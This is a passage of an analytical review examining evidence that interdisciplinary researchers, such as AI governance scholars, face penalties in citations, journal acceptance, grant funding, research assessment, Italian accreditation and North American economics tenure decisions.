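If the dossiers close at the end of the fifth year, the oldest paper has had five years to gather citations and the newest only one. The professor with early peaks has 36 + 30 + 22 + 12 + 4 = 104 citations. The other has 19 + 13 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 45, less than half as many, for work that will do equally well in the long run. Both have an h-index of 4, because the index cannot rise much with so few papers. A committee would therefore see a large difference if it looked at total citations but none if it looked only at the h-index.

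These numbers exaggerate the problem because they rest on the assumption that papers whose citations peak later end up with no more citations than other papers. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the least interdisciplinary group received fewer citations per year than the others throughout the ten years. If that holds for assistant professors, the average interdisciplinary paper peaks later but is not behind in citations at tenure review. But earlier research, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, found that interdisciplinary papers received fewer citations in the short term, so the question remains open.

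Most of the favourable results also come from counting citations over longer periods than a tenure committee has. Berkes and colleagues allowed at least eight years for citations to build up, Xu and colleagues allowed ten, and many of the articles Leahey and colleagues studied were much older than that. Fontana and colleagues used five years, closer to the tenure clock, and found the clearest losses. They also measured interdisciplinarity differently, so the shorter period may not be the reason.

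Citations to AI papers may not follow the same timetable. More than 70% of the papers that Zhang and colleagues analysed came from medicine, chemistry, biology and physics, and AI research goes out of date faster than most of that work. A governance paper about the AI systems of 2026 might attract readers quickly because the topic is urgent. But if lawyers take five years to discover it, the systems it describes may be obsolete, and the late peak in citations may never come.

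### Field averages and journal lists

Citation counts, like h-indices, run higher in some fields than in others. Larivière and Gingras found that papers that cite citation-heavy disciplines tend to be cited by them in turn, which raises their totals. A philosopher who writes for machine-learning researchers may therefore look very successful beside other philosophers, whatever the quality of the work.

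The usual remedy is field normalization, which divides a paper's citations by the average for its journal's field. This can create a new distortion for interdisciplinary work. Suppose the average is 40 citations in machine learning and 5 in philosophy. A governance paper with 20 citations would score 0.5 if it appeared in a machine-learning journal and 4 if it appeared in a philosophy journal.

An alternative is to divide each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so that a citation from a paper with 20 references counts as 1/20. This corrects for differences in how many references citing papers list, without requiring anyone to decide which field the cited work belongs to.

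Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2012), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, showed how much the choice can matter. They compared three British units in innovation studies, the social science of how new technologies arise and affect society, with three leading business schools. Like AI governance, innovation studies starts from practical problems and links social science to engineering. By several measures, the innovation studies units were more interdisciplinary than the business schools.

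Rafols and colleagues scored each unit's publications from 2006 to 2010 using a journal list from the Association of Business Schools. The list grades journals from 1 to 4, plus a higher grade of 4*, which they counted as 5. Its stated uses include guiding "appointment, promotion and reward committees". Rafols and colleagues then compared these scores with citations.

| Unit | Average journal grade | Citations per paper | Adjusted for the journal's field | Adjusted for the citing papers |
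|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation studies) | 2.82 | 2.69 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| Sussex (innovation studies) | 2.65 | 5.11 | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| Manchester (innovation studies) | 2.54 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 0.09 |
| Imperial College (business) | 3.36 | 5.30 | 3.34 | 0.13 |
| Warwick (business) | 3.01 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 0.07 |
| London (business) | 3.92 | 5.04 | 3.60 | 0.11 |

All three business schools beat all three innovation units on journal grades. On citations per paper, Sussex was level with the London and Imperial business schools, and Manchester was ahead of Warwick. Edinburgh came last on both citations per paper and the field-adjusted figure, but first when Rafols and colleagues adjusted for the citing papers. These figures cover only six units and have wide margins of error, so they can't establish which unit is best, but they show that good journal grades and good citation records need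 not go together.

The list's 4* journals were mostly in management, business and finance, while those graded 2 also covered areas such as geography, sociology and engineering. The small number of 4* journals explains part of the difference, but Rafols and colleagues argue that the top grade really was confined to the core of the discipline. Many of the innovation units' papers were also in journals outside the list, which covered only 43% of Edinburgh's papers and 51% of Sussex's, compared with 93% of the London school's. If an assessment asks for four papers in listed journals, a researcher with half their work outside the list has to publish about eight.

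A tenure committee can do the same thing without a formal list. If a computer science department has a handful of top machine-learning conferences in mind, it may give a FAccT paper less credit even when the paper has more citations than most papers at those conferences. The candidate can point to the citations, but there may not be many yet if the dossier closes after five years.

Rafols and colleagues could not fully separate two explanations for the low journal grades. The list may undervalue the journals that publish interdisciplinary work, or leading disciplinary journals may reject interdisciplinary papers as good as the ones they accept. A committee could correct the first problem by reading the papers or checking their citations. The rejections would happen before the committee meets, and it could not detect them from a candidate's citation record.

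## Records of peer review: papers and grants

Publishers and research funders keep records of both rejected and accepted work, so researchers can use them to compare success rates directly, which citation data do not allow. The records are confidential, and few researchers have obtained them. Those few found a very small penalty for some kinds of interdisciplinary paper and a larger one for grant proposals, though not at every funder.

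In surveys such as *Not real or too soft?* (2025), interdisciplinary authors often complain of unsuitable reviewers. But most authors have work rejected at some point, so only a comparison with other authors can show whether interdisciplinary authors fare worse.

### Topic and knowledge base

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) provides the best evidence on journals. It analyses 128,950 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2022 to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing. Most of the journals cover the physical sciences, but they also include *Physics Education* and *Environmental Research: Health*.

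Xiang and colleagues gave each manuscript two scores. Topic interdisciplinarity measures how far the paper's subject crosses fields. They calculated it from the title and abstract, which a machine classifier had sorted into 19 broad fields such as biology and political science. Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity, calculated the same way, measures how far the works the paper cites cross fields. Both scores use the Rao–Stirling formula, and two fields count as close if the classifier often assigns them to the same paper. The classifier almost never pairs computer science with philosophy, so a paper on the ethics of AI would score high.

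A paper can have an interdisciplinary topic without an interdisciplinary knowledge base, or the reverse. Suppose that a computer scientist writes about how a city should audit the AI systems it buys. The abstract discusses both testing methods and public accountability, but nearly all the references are to machine-learning papers, so only the topic is interdisciplinary. A second paper, with a single-discipline topic but an interdisciplinary knowledge base, proposes a test for whether a language model is hiding something. Its abstract reads like any other machine-learning abstract, but the authors took the design from psychologists' work on lying and auditors' work on fraud, and they cite both.

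A manuscript one standard deviation above average in topic interdisciplinarity was 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while one equally far above average in knowledge-base interdisciplinarity was 0.9 points more likely. Reviewers' recommendations followed the same pattern. The share of favourable reviews was 0.4 points lower for topic and 0.7 points higher for knowledge base. The regressions adjusted for journal, year, article type, numbers of authors and references, and the authors' earlier publications and citations.

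These figures match the regressions that include one measure at a time. Papers with broad topics also tend to have broad references (the correlation is 0.56), so including only one measure understates the effect of each. When Xiang and colleagues put both into one regression, the coefficients grew to the equivalent of about 2 points in each direction.

In their final model, the effect of the topic can also depend on the references. The table applies the model's coefficients to four versions of a paper on auditing AI. "Broad" means one standard deviation above the average manuscript and "narrow" means one below.

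| Topic | References | Chance of acceptance, compared with an average manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Narrow | about 5 points lower |
| Broad | Broad | about 1 point higher |
| Narrow | Broad | about 3 points higher |
| Narrow | Narrow | about 1 point higher |

Only the first version does badly, because it covers more fields than it draws on. A paper with broad references does slightly worse with a broad topic than with a narrow one, but no worse than the average manuscript.

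Xiang and colleagues suggest that editors may send a broad paper to reviewers from several disciplines, each of whom expects to see their own literature in it. If so, citing political scientists could improve the city audit paper's chances. However, a computer scientist who has not read any political science may also have written a worse paper about accountability, which a longer reference list would not fix. Xiang and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

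Similar results have come from at least one social science. Xiang and colleagues cite work by Dai and others, who found that finance preprints were less likely to reach a top journal if their text fitted poorly with established fields, and more likely to if they cited work from outside finance.

### Journals that invite interdisciplinary work

The averages combine journals with different results. The publisher labels 10 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary and lists another 18 under more than one subject. In these 28 journals, both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better reviews and more acceptances.

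In the other 34, both kinds were associated with fewer acceptances. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless advise authors to cite widely even when writing for a single-discipline journal. Their results support this advice only with respect to reviews, which were no worse for papers with broad references. Perhaps editors rejected some of these papers before review, or overruled the reviewers.

For AI governance, the closest equivalents to the 28 journals are probably conferences such as FAccT and AIES. Large machine-learning conferences are more like single-discipline journals, although some now invite position papers on policy. Law reviews, which students edit, fit neither description. The study also contains few combinations of very distant fields, such as physics and social science, though AI governance often involves such combinations.

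The data also omit many rejected manuscripts. Xiang and colleagues could score a manuscript only if they found it in a public database, and a rejected manuscript gets there only if another journal publishes it or its authors post it online. As a result, rejected papers made up 60.5% of all submissions but 45.1% of the sample. If the missing ones included many papers with broad topics that no journal would publish, the true penalty is larger than 1.2 points.

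At least in the natural sciences, harsh refereeing alone probably doesn't explain why published interdisciplinary papers are well cited. The penalty in acceptance is only a few points, and it would probably be too small even if it were several times larger.

### Australian research grants

The penalty is larger in the best-known study of grants. For *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) obtained all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme funds basic research in every discipline, including the humanities, and then supported roughly 15–20% of proposals. American researchers had long suspected such a bias. *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields* mentions an early study by Porter and Rossini, who found that reviewers were less likely to favour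 interdisciplinary proposals and blamed the lack of an established group of peers to judge them.

Australian grant applicants must describe their project with one or more of 1,238 field codes and give each a percentage. The codes form a tree in which phylogeny, for example, belongs to evolutionary biology, which belongs to biological sciences. Bromham and colleagues, who are biologists, borrowed a measure that ecologists use to describe how evenly the species in a habitat are spread over the evolutionary tree. They replaced the species with field codes and called the result interdisciplinary distance.

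In effect, the distance is the Rao–Stirling index divided by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of codes. This puts every proposal on a scale from 0 to 1, however many codes it has. A proposal with one code scores 0. If an applicant gives 50% each to two fields as far apart as the tree allows, the index is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. If the split is 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. A proposal split equally between two closely related fields still scores low.

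The chance of funding fell steadily as the distance rose, from a fitted success rate of 20.5% at a distance of 0 to 17.4% at 0.5 and 14.7% at 1. The most interdisciplinary proposals were therefore 5.8 percentage points less likely to succeed than those with a single code, a relative drop of 28%. Both components of the measure, the evenness of the split and the distance between the fields, contributed to the drop. Fontana and colleagues found that the same two features reduced citations in Florida.

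Bromham and colleagues tested several other explanations for the association. It remained when they adjusted for the year, the number of codes, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. They also considered whether interdisciplinary proposals simply had the average success rate of their component fields. In that case, applicants from fields with low success rates should have gained by adding a more successful field, but applicants from nearly all fields did worse. They also searched titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary". Proposals with these words had higher distance scores and lower success rates.

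The most serious objection is that nobody measured the quality of the proposals. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality from others, and that combining perspectives can produce a less focused plan. They add that interdisciplinary projects may yield fewer papers, which is the production penalty. If so, reviewers who consider applicants' publication records would mark down interdisciplinary researchers for their earlier output, even if those reviewers had no objection to the new project. The adjustment for type of university captures little of this, because researchers at the same university have very different records.

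The applicants also chose the codes themselves. Xiang and colleagues describe such codes as a declaration of the categories in which applicants want their work to compete. An experienced philosopher who wants to study machine learning might enter 100% philosophy because their reputation is strongest there, while a less experienced colleague with the same project might enter 50% for each field. If this happens often, the single-code group contains some of the strongest interdisciplinary proposals, and the study exaggerates the penalty. Other applicants may add codes for fields they barely use, which would make the measure less accurate and probably make the penalty look smaller.

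### Grants without disciplinary panels

Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, found no penalty for interdisciplinary proposals at another funder, European Cooperation in Science and Technology (COST), which pays for international research networks. They studied 1,928 proposals and 5,330 evaluations written by 3,050 reviewers between 2015 and 2017. The effect of interdisciplinarity on scores was negligible and not statistically significant. It did not vary with the proposal's field or the reviewer's expertise, and there was no sign that reviewers were protecting their own fields.

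Unlike most funders, COST has no disciplinary panels. Seeber (2022) explains in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that a proposal combining physics and chemistry usually has to go to the physics panel or the chemistry panel, where it competes with proposals that fit the panel better. COST puts all its proposals into one pool. Applicants name up to five research areas, and COST uses these to find reviewers with matching expertise.

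This suggests that panels cause the penalty, but the comparison with Australia is weak evidence because the two programmes also differ in what they fund. A COST network brings together researchers from many countries, and reviewers may expect it to include several disciplines, whereas the Australian programme funds specific research projects. Seeber is cautious about the mechanism and says it is still unclear whether the method would work for grants to individuals or small teams. A funder could find out by sending the same proposals through both systems.

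Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, studied the mechanism more directly by observing grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewing their members. Panellists tended to judge only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour the kind of research they did themselves. They can do both without being hostile to other disciplines. A lawyer reading a proposal on AI liability will naturally concentrate on the law, and may find less of it than in a purely legal proposal.

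### The UK research assessment

The United Kingdom assesses published research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), whose results determine how the government distributes billions of pounds to universities. In the 2021 round, 34 panels, each covering one field or a few related ones, graded articles from one star (recognised nationally) to four (world-leading). Two assessors read each article and agreed on a grade. They were told to ignore the journal, and most panels could not consult citation counts. Their task was closer to a conscientious tenure committee's than to a journal referee's, because they judged finished work that researchers had chosen as their best.

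Universities could flag an article as interdisciplinary. REF 2021's *Interdisciplinary Research Advisory Panel* (2022) reported that flagged and unflagged work received very similar scores, as REF 2014's *Output profiles and diversity* had for the previous round. But the 2021 flags were almost useless, since some universities flagged nothing and others flagged most of what they submitted, and the panels ended up ignoring the flags. If universities flag work almost at random, flagged and unflagged work will score similarly whether or not assessors are biased.

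The consultancy Technopolis avoided this problem by measuring the diversity of each output's references. It found that outputs with more diverse references received somewhat lower grades, and suggested that the work was slightly worse or that assessors were slightly biased against it. Xiang and colleagues found that diverse references helped, though not with acceptance in single-discipline journals. The REF panels are also organised by field, so the two findings need not conflict.

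*Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (Thelwall, 2023) compared the assessors' grades for 73,612 articles from 2014 to 2017 with grades based only on citations, adjusted for field and year. If assessors undervalue interdisciplinary work, articles flagged as interdisciplinary should do better on the citation-based grade. They did in 20 of the 34 panels, which could easily be chance.

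The gain was clear in only two panels, economics and a second that is labelled law in the study's table but politics in its text. The table lists 25 flagged articles in economics and 59 in law, and with 34 panels tested, one or two might stand out by chance. The study concludes that citation data would not disadvantage interdisciplinary researchers overall in appointments, promotions or tenure. That conclusion applies to citations adjusted for field and at least three years old, so it is little help to a candidate whose most important papers appeared in the year before the review. The unreliable flags could also have hidden a real difference.

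The most useful REF study for tenure compares the grades that different panels gave the same article, instead of relying on flags. Co-authors at different universities sometimes submitted an article to different panels, which graded it separately. In *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) found 8,015 such articles. The panels' grades agreed 58.9% of the time. For a typical article, which only one author submits, the researchers estimated that two panels would agree about 53% of the time, compared with 70% for two independent assessments within one panel. Two articles picked at random would have the same grade 38.5% of the time.

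The 70% estimate is shaky because Thelwall and colleagues had to base it on 44 archaeology articles, since most panels made sure that duplicate copies received the same grade. But the 58.9% figure is a direct count, and it means that two panels of senior academics gave the same article different grades about four times in ten.

Some panels were also stricter than others. The table shows the panels closest to AI governance. The last column gives the average difference in stars between the panel's grade and the other panel's when the two disagreed.

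| Panel | Comparisons with other panels | Disagreements | Average difference when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 524 | 230 (44%) | +0.17 |
| Law | 99 | 54 (55%) | +0.04 |
| Politics and international studies | 156 | 87 (56%) | −0.33 |
| Philosophy | 9 | 2 (22%) | 0.00 |

Computer scientists were slightly generous and political scientists noticeably strict, while there were too few philosophy articles to draw a conclusion. An AI governance scholar whose article is read by both a computer science and a politics department could reasonably expect the computer scientists to judge it more favorably. The comparison doesn't show which panel was right, and most of the shared articles it covers are probably unrelated to AI.

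### Accepted papers and successful grants in the tenure file

Because a tenure file normally omits rejections, these penalties affect it only through the papers and grants that are missing.

For papers, the loss should usually be small, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal and mainly lose time. Suppose each journal accepts 33% of submissions, as the physics publisher did, and takes four months to decide. An average paper then needs about three attempts. Lowering its chance of acceptance by 1.2 percentage points adds roughly two weeks to the total. For the paper with a broad topic and narrow references, whose chance is 5 points lower, the delay is about two months. Such a delay would keep a paper out of the tenure file only if the author finished it shortly before the deadline.

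A candidate could avoid even this by submitting to journals and conferences that invite interdisciplinary work. But departments often value these outlets less, as the business school journal list showed. The candidate may have to choose between a higher chance of acceptance and more credit for each paper, and the published record will not show the reasons for that choice.

Grants are a bigger problem because success is rarer and the money makes later work possible. At the Australian rates, a researcher who applies three times has a 50% chance of winning at least one grant with single-code proposals and a 38% chance with the most interdisciplinary ones. (This treats the three decisions as independent, which overstates both figures if the same people tend to win repeatedly.) Out of 100 assistant professors in each group, 12 more in the interdisciplinary group would reach tenure review without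 a grant. In computer science, going without a grant could also mean fewer PhD students and papers. A philosopher or law professor can do most of their research without a grant and would lose less.

If reviewers undervalue interdisciplinary proposals, an interdisciplinary candidate who has won as many grants as a specialist probably wrote better proposals, and a committee that treats their records as equal would underrate that candidate. But if the interdisciplinary proposals failed because they were weaker, equal treatment is correct. The Australian data cannot show which explanation is true. A committee could learn more by asking for the reviewers' reports on a failed application, which would at least show whether the reviewers had understood it.

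## Records of decisions on candidates: accreditation and tenure

Unlike journal referees and grant panels, who judge one piece of work, a tenure committee decides whether to keep a colleague for decades. Few researchers have obtained records of such decisions. The two most relevant studies seem to disagree, but both may be right because they probably measured different things. In Italy, panels were much less likely to accredit candidates who had published mostly outside the panel's discipline. In elite North American economics departments, interdisciplinary research made no significant difference to tenure.

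### Doubts about quality and boundary maintenance

Evaluators could mark down a candidate who works across fields because they doubt the candidate's quality. They may be unable to judge half of the record, or they may assume that a generalist is less skilled than a specialist. A computer scientist who has never read a law review cannot tell whether an article in one is any good, and might suspect that its author turned to law because the technical work was going badly.

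If mixed profiles are penalized because they raise doubts about a candidate's ability, a strong record should shrink the penalty. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) cites research on Hollywood actors that found a mixed profile hurt novices much more than veterans, whose ability was less in doubt.

Fini and colleagues propose another reason, which they call boundary maintenance: evaluators reject outsiders to protect their discipline's identity, even when they do not doubt the candidate's ability. On this account, the penalty should grow as the candidate's record improves, because a stronger outsider is a greater threat. A leading AI governance scholar in a computer science department might attract money and students, edit journals and press for more hires in policy, while a mediocre one would change little.

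The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A clear account of why law articles matter would help a committee that cannot judge them, but it might alarm one that is defending its field.

### The Italian qualification of 2012

Fini and colleagues tested the two explanations on the first round of Italy's national accreditation scheme for associate and full professors. Candidates applied in one or more of 184 official disciplines, such as astrophysics. Each discipline had a panel of five full professors, four drawn by lot from eligible professors in Italy and one from abroad. A candidate needed four votes for accreditation.

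The Italian ministry published the résumés and the decisions. Fini and colleagues analysed 55,497 résumés from 38,394 people in the 174 disciplines whose panels had finished their work. The panels accredited 43% of them.

To measure how well a candidate fitted a discipline, the researchers looked at where its senior members published. They used the pool of professors eligible to serve on the panel, about 35 per discipline. Disciplinary match is the share of a candidate's journal articles that appeared in the same journals as the pool's:

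match = Σ min(N_j, M_j) ÷ Σ N_j

where N_j is the number of articles the candidate published in journal j, and M_j is the number the pool published there. Suppose a candidate has ten articles. Five are in a journal where the pool has published 40, three are in a journal where the pool has published one, and two are in a journal the pool has never used. The match is (5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.6. The average in the study was 0.48.

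Fini and colleagues measured a candidate's performance by adding up the impact factors of the journals in which each of the candidate's articles had appeared, then taking the logarithm of the total. A journal's impact factor is the number of citations in one year to its articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles.

The table gives the estimated chances of accreditation for candidates who were otherwise average in age, grants and other respects. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean one standard deviation below and above average performance.

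| Record | High match | Low match | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| Stronger | 75% | 38% | 49% |

The penalty grew with performance, as boundary maintenance predicts. A stronger record still raised low-match candidates' chances from 21% to 38%, though it helped them less than it helped everyone else. The four researchers wrote in Times Higher Education's *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* (2022) that the disadvantage increases with the candidate's track record. This is true of the gap between low-match candidates and specialists, but a stronger record improved the chances of every group in the table.

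The voting rule probably enlarged the penalty. If panel members voted independently, a candidate with a 75% chance of winning at least four of the five votes would have an 81% chance of winning each member's vote. For a candidate with a 38% chance, the figure would be 62%. If three votes had been enough, these candidates would have had success rates of 95% and 72%, and the penalty would have been 24% instead of 49%. Panel members influence one another, so this is only a rough guide, but an American department that decides by simple majority could have the same doubts as an Italian panel and turn away far fewer people.

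### Small, distinctive and typical

Fini and colleagues looked for further signs of boundary maintenance by comparing disciplines, which ranged from 71 to 915 members. They expected professors to feel more threatened in small disciplines and in distinctive ones, whose journals other fields do not use. Astrophysics scored 0.50 for distinctiveness and applied physics 0.04. The researchers also expected panels to be more protective when their members were typical of the discipline. In separate models, each of these three features made the penalty grow faster with performance.

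These results are not equally convincing. The effect of size disappeared when the researchers put all three features into one model. The typicality score is the overlap between the panel's articles and the pool's, as a share of everything the pool had published. Four of the five panel members came from the pool, so all their articles overlap with it automatically, and the score mostly reflects how much of the pool's output they wrote. A panel with four prolific members from the pool would score as highly typical even if their work was unusual, and so would almost any panel drawn from a very small pool.

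The result for distinctiveness held up better, but it also has a simpler explanation. If a discipline has its own journals, work published elsewhere may really be further from what the discipline studies.

### Outsiders and people who span fields

Disciplinary match measures how well someone fits the discipline to which they applied, not whether they work across fields. A philosopher with ten articles in philosophy journals would have a match near 1 in philosophy and near 0 in computer science. If this person applied to both panels, the study would treat the résumé sent to computer science as highly multidisciplinary, even though the person had published only in philosophy. Someone who had split ten articles equally between the two fields would score about 0.5 with either panel.

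The published penalties are for candidates more like the philosopher. Judging from the study's coefficients, "low match" and "high match" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, or about 0.10 and 0.86, so a low-match candidate had published about one article in ten in the discipline's usual journals.

The same coefficients give a rough estimate for a candidate who is half inside the discipline, with a match of 0.5. This candidate's chance of accreditation is about 26% with a weaker record and 58% with a stronger one. Compared with high-match candidates, the penalties are about 16% and 23%, so they still grow with performance but are only about half as large as the published ones. An AI governance scholar in a computer science department is more likely to resemble this candidate than the philosopher.

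Fini and colleagues adjusted for whether a candidate already held an Italian post in another discipline, and 12% of candidates did. Another 48% held no Italian faculty post and so had no official discipline. For that group, the adjustment cannot distinguish complete outsiders from people who combine fields.

A third possible reason for the penalty is that panels understand and admire a candidate's record but think it belongs to another subject. An outstanding record in particle physics, for example, is not a strong argument for a chair in philosophy. If panels discount work that is irrelevant to the job, a better record will help outsiders less than insiders, as in the table, even if nobody on the panel feels threatened.

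The researchers tried to rule this out by measuring performance only in journals that the discipline's own pool had used. The pattern remained statistically significant but became much weaker. With all journals included, each step up in performance multiplied the odds of accreditation by a factor 35% larger for candidates with a perfect match than for those with none. This difference fell to 9% when the researchers included only the discipline's journals. The comparison is approximate because the two scales are not identical, but most of the original pattern seems to reflect achievements outside the discipline, which panels had a fair reason to discount. The remaining 9% difference is modest but is better evidence for boundary maintenance.

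Fini and colleagues also checked whether panels simply found the outside work hard to judge. They counted the subject categories in which each panel had published, assuming that broader panels are better at reading unfamiliar work. The extra penalty for strong candidates was smaller with broader panels but did not vanish. This could mean these panels understood the candidates better, or that their members were less attached to the discipline's traditions.

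The interviews that accompany the statistics are also mixed. Some panel members described themselves as representatives of their discipline, but another worried about quality, saying that a multidisciplinary candidate might be "a jack of all trades with no proper research profile".

### Lawyers and computer scientists in the Italian data

The measure of performance is especially poor for the fields that contribute to AI governance. Among the publications in the résumés that had a serial number, only about 61% were in journals with an impact factor. Books do not count, and neither do most computer science conference papers. The hypothetical candidate with ten publications on auditing AI, six of them conference papers, would have at most four that count.

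On the study's scale, a "weaker" record has a total impact factor of about 1 or less, and a "stronger" one has about 100. A weaker record could belong to someone who has hardly published, or to a respected legal scholar with two books and a dozen articles in Italian law journals that the database does not cover.

This could distort the main result. Suppose physics panels care a lot about journals, while law panels mostly read books. Physicists have high totals and match scores that predict success, while lawyers have totals near zero and match scores that predict very little, because the database includes so few of their articles. If a researcher pools the two groups, the penalty for low match will appear to grow with performance, even if it does not depend on performance within either field. The main model does not remove this problem, because it allows accreditation rates to differ between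 14 broad areas but gives match and performance the same weight in all of them.

The Italian data show clearly that candidates with few publications in a discipline's usual journals did worse, even when they had good records elsewhere. The evidence that panels were keeping out strong rivals is weaker. In their article for a general audience, the four researchers recommend instructing panels to favour multidisciplinary candidates and including members with less at stake in the discipline. The second idea is more attractive because it might help whichever explanation is correct, provided the new members can judge work from outside the discipline.

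They also warn that crossing fields may especially harm established scientists. The data do not really test this, because they compare different people at one point in time and do not follow anyone who moved into a second field.

### Tenure in elite economics departments

*How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments*, a preprint, uses the CVs of 553 tenure-track economists at top-50 universities in North America, covering 2000 to 2024. Economists who conducted interdisciplinary research were not significantly more or less likely to receive tenure.

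The preprint uses propensity score matching, a method for comparing similar people in different groups when they can't be assigned to those groups at random. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a person belongs to one group, given their other characteristics. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021), for example, uses this method to compare investigators funded across research councils with those funded within one.

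A researcher studying economists might first estimate how likely each person is to do interdisciplinary work, given their university, PhD year and gender. The researcher would then pair each economist who does such work with one who does not but has a similar estimated probability (for example, both close to 0.30), and compare the two groups' tenure rates. This method can balance only the characteristics that are in the data. If the interdisciplinary economists were also more talented, and the data did not record this, the difference in talent could hide a tenure penalty for interdisciplinary work.

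Matching can also remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Economists value five journals very highly, including the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, examined job histories in the top 35 US departments and found that articles in these journals strongly influence tenure. The preprint also found that such articles significantly increased the odds of tenure.

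Suppose there are 100 interdisciplinary economists and 100 equally able specialists. The five journals accept interdisciplinary work less readily, so fewer of the interdisciplinary economists have a strong record in them. The departments treat both groups the same, granting tenure to 70% of those with a strong record and 20% of the rest.

| | Interdisciplinary | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record in the five journals | 40 people, 28 tenured | 60 people, 42 tenured |
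| No strong record there | 60 people, 12 tenured | 40 people, 8 tenured |
| Total tenured | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Interdisciplinary economists are ten percentage points less likely to get tenure, but there is no difference among economists with matching publication records in the five journals.

According to the preprint's abstract, interdisciplinary research does not disadvantage economists. If the matching included publications in the five journals, the result supports only the narrower claim that such research does no further harm once the articles have been published. If it did not, the result covers more of the process, including journal editors' decisions.

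A similar problem could arise with how long economists take to finish their education. In the preprint, each additional year between the bachelor's degree and the PhD reduced the likelihood of tenure by 10%. If the effect compounds, someone who spends three of those years on a law degree, which an AI governance scholar may need, would be about 27% less likely to get tenure. A study that matched people on the length of their education would leave this reduction out of the effect of interdisciplinary work.

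The small sample is another reason for caution. If a fifth of the 553 economists did interdisciplinary research, there would be about 110 matched pairs. With a tenure rate of around 50%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so a ten-point penalty, as large as the one for weaker records in Italy, could easily go unnoticed. CVs also tend to be easier to find for people who stayed in universities, so such a sample may include too few people who were refused tenure and left.

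### How both results could be true

The economics departments had already hired the people they were judging. A department that dislikes interdisciplinary work can avoid hiring anyone who does it, and Zheng and colleagues found that interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to posts at top universities. Those who are hired may be unusually good, or may do a kind of interdisciplinary work that the department likes. The Italian panels also assessed people who had never held a post in the discipline. With other characteristics held equal, candidates who already held one had about 4.4 times the odds of accreditation of those with no Italian faculty post. Tenure candidates resemble the candidates who already held a post, so the full Italian penalty probably overstates the penalty in tenure review.

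Screening can begin as early as PhD admissions. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university. After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, they estimated that an applicant making an average-sized move from another field was 5.3% less likely to be admitted, a difference of less than one percentage point when 15% of applicants get in. A recommender from the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage, although the result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance between fields.

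That pattern fits doubts about quality better than boundary maintenance. A new PhD student poses little threat to a discipline, and a letter from someone in the field would naturally reassure the admissions committee. The committee's doubts may also be reasonable. Among those who enrolled, students who had made an average-sized move completed their degrees at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time, and they were no more likely to produce exceptional research.

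The two studies of professors may also differ in what they count as interdisciplinary. An economist who works with doctors on hospital prices is doing interdisciplinary research, but would have a high disciplinary match in economics if the work appeared in the *American Economic Review* and a low one if it appeared in medical journals. Departments may well accept unfamiliar topics and methods as long as the results appear in familiar journals. If so, the Italian penalty is mainly for publishing outside those journals, and the economics result shows that crossing fields does little harm to researchers who publish in them.

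For an AI governance scholar, the choice of outlet may matter more than the topic. A computer science department might more readily accept a paper on legal liability published at ICML than the same argument in a law review. Economics may be an extreme case, however, because economists largely agree on which journals are best. Computer scientists agree much less, so a candidate in their department can choose from more outlets but is less sure how colleagues will rate each one.

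Some evidence also suggests that economists do not simply favour people like themselves. In a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Walls found no sign that having more tenured empirical researchers in a department improved an empirical economist's chance of tenure. This counts only slightly against boundary maintenance, because theorists and empirical researchers are both economists, and professors might accept a different kind of economist but still object to a sociologist.

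Records of decisions can't show what the evaluators were thinking. *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2025) instead uses interviews to study how departments justify their standards.

### Experiments on evaluators

An experiment could avoid many of these difficulties by sending professors the same record under different disciplinary labels and asking whether they would support the candidate for tenure. Any difference in the answers would then come from the label. No such experiment seems to have been published, although several have varied other features of a CV.

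Eaton, Saunders and colleagues (2019) asked 251 biology and physics professors at eight American universities to rate the competence, hireability and likeability of an applicant for a postdoctoral job. Each professor saw one of eight CVs, which were identical except for a name chosen to suggest the applicant's race and gender. Their design is a good model for a study of disciplinary bias, which could change the PhD department from computer science to law and keep the publications the same.

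The experiment closest to the question of tenure varied the rank of journals. In *Impact of Lower Rated Journals on Economists’ Judgments of Publication Lists*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Knetsch (2017) asked economists at 44 universities to rate a list of publications. Some saw a short list of articles in highly rated journals, and others saw the same list with additional articles in lower-rated journals. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, the short list that included top-five journals averaged 8.1 and the longer one 7.6. When the researchers replaced two of the leading journals with middling ones, the averages were 7.0 and 6.3.

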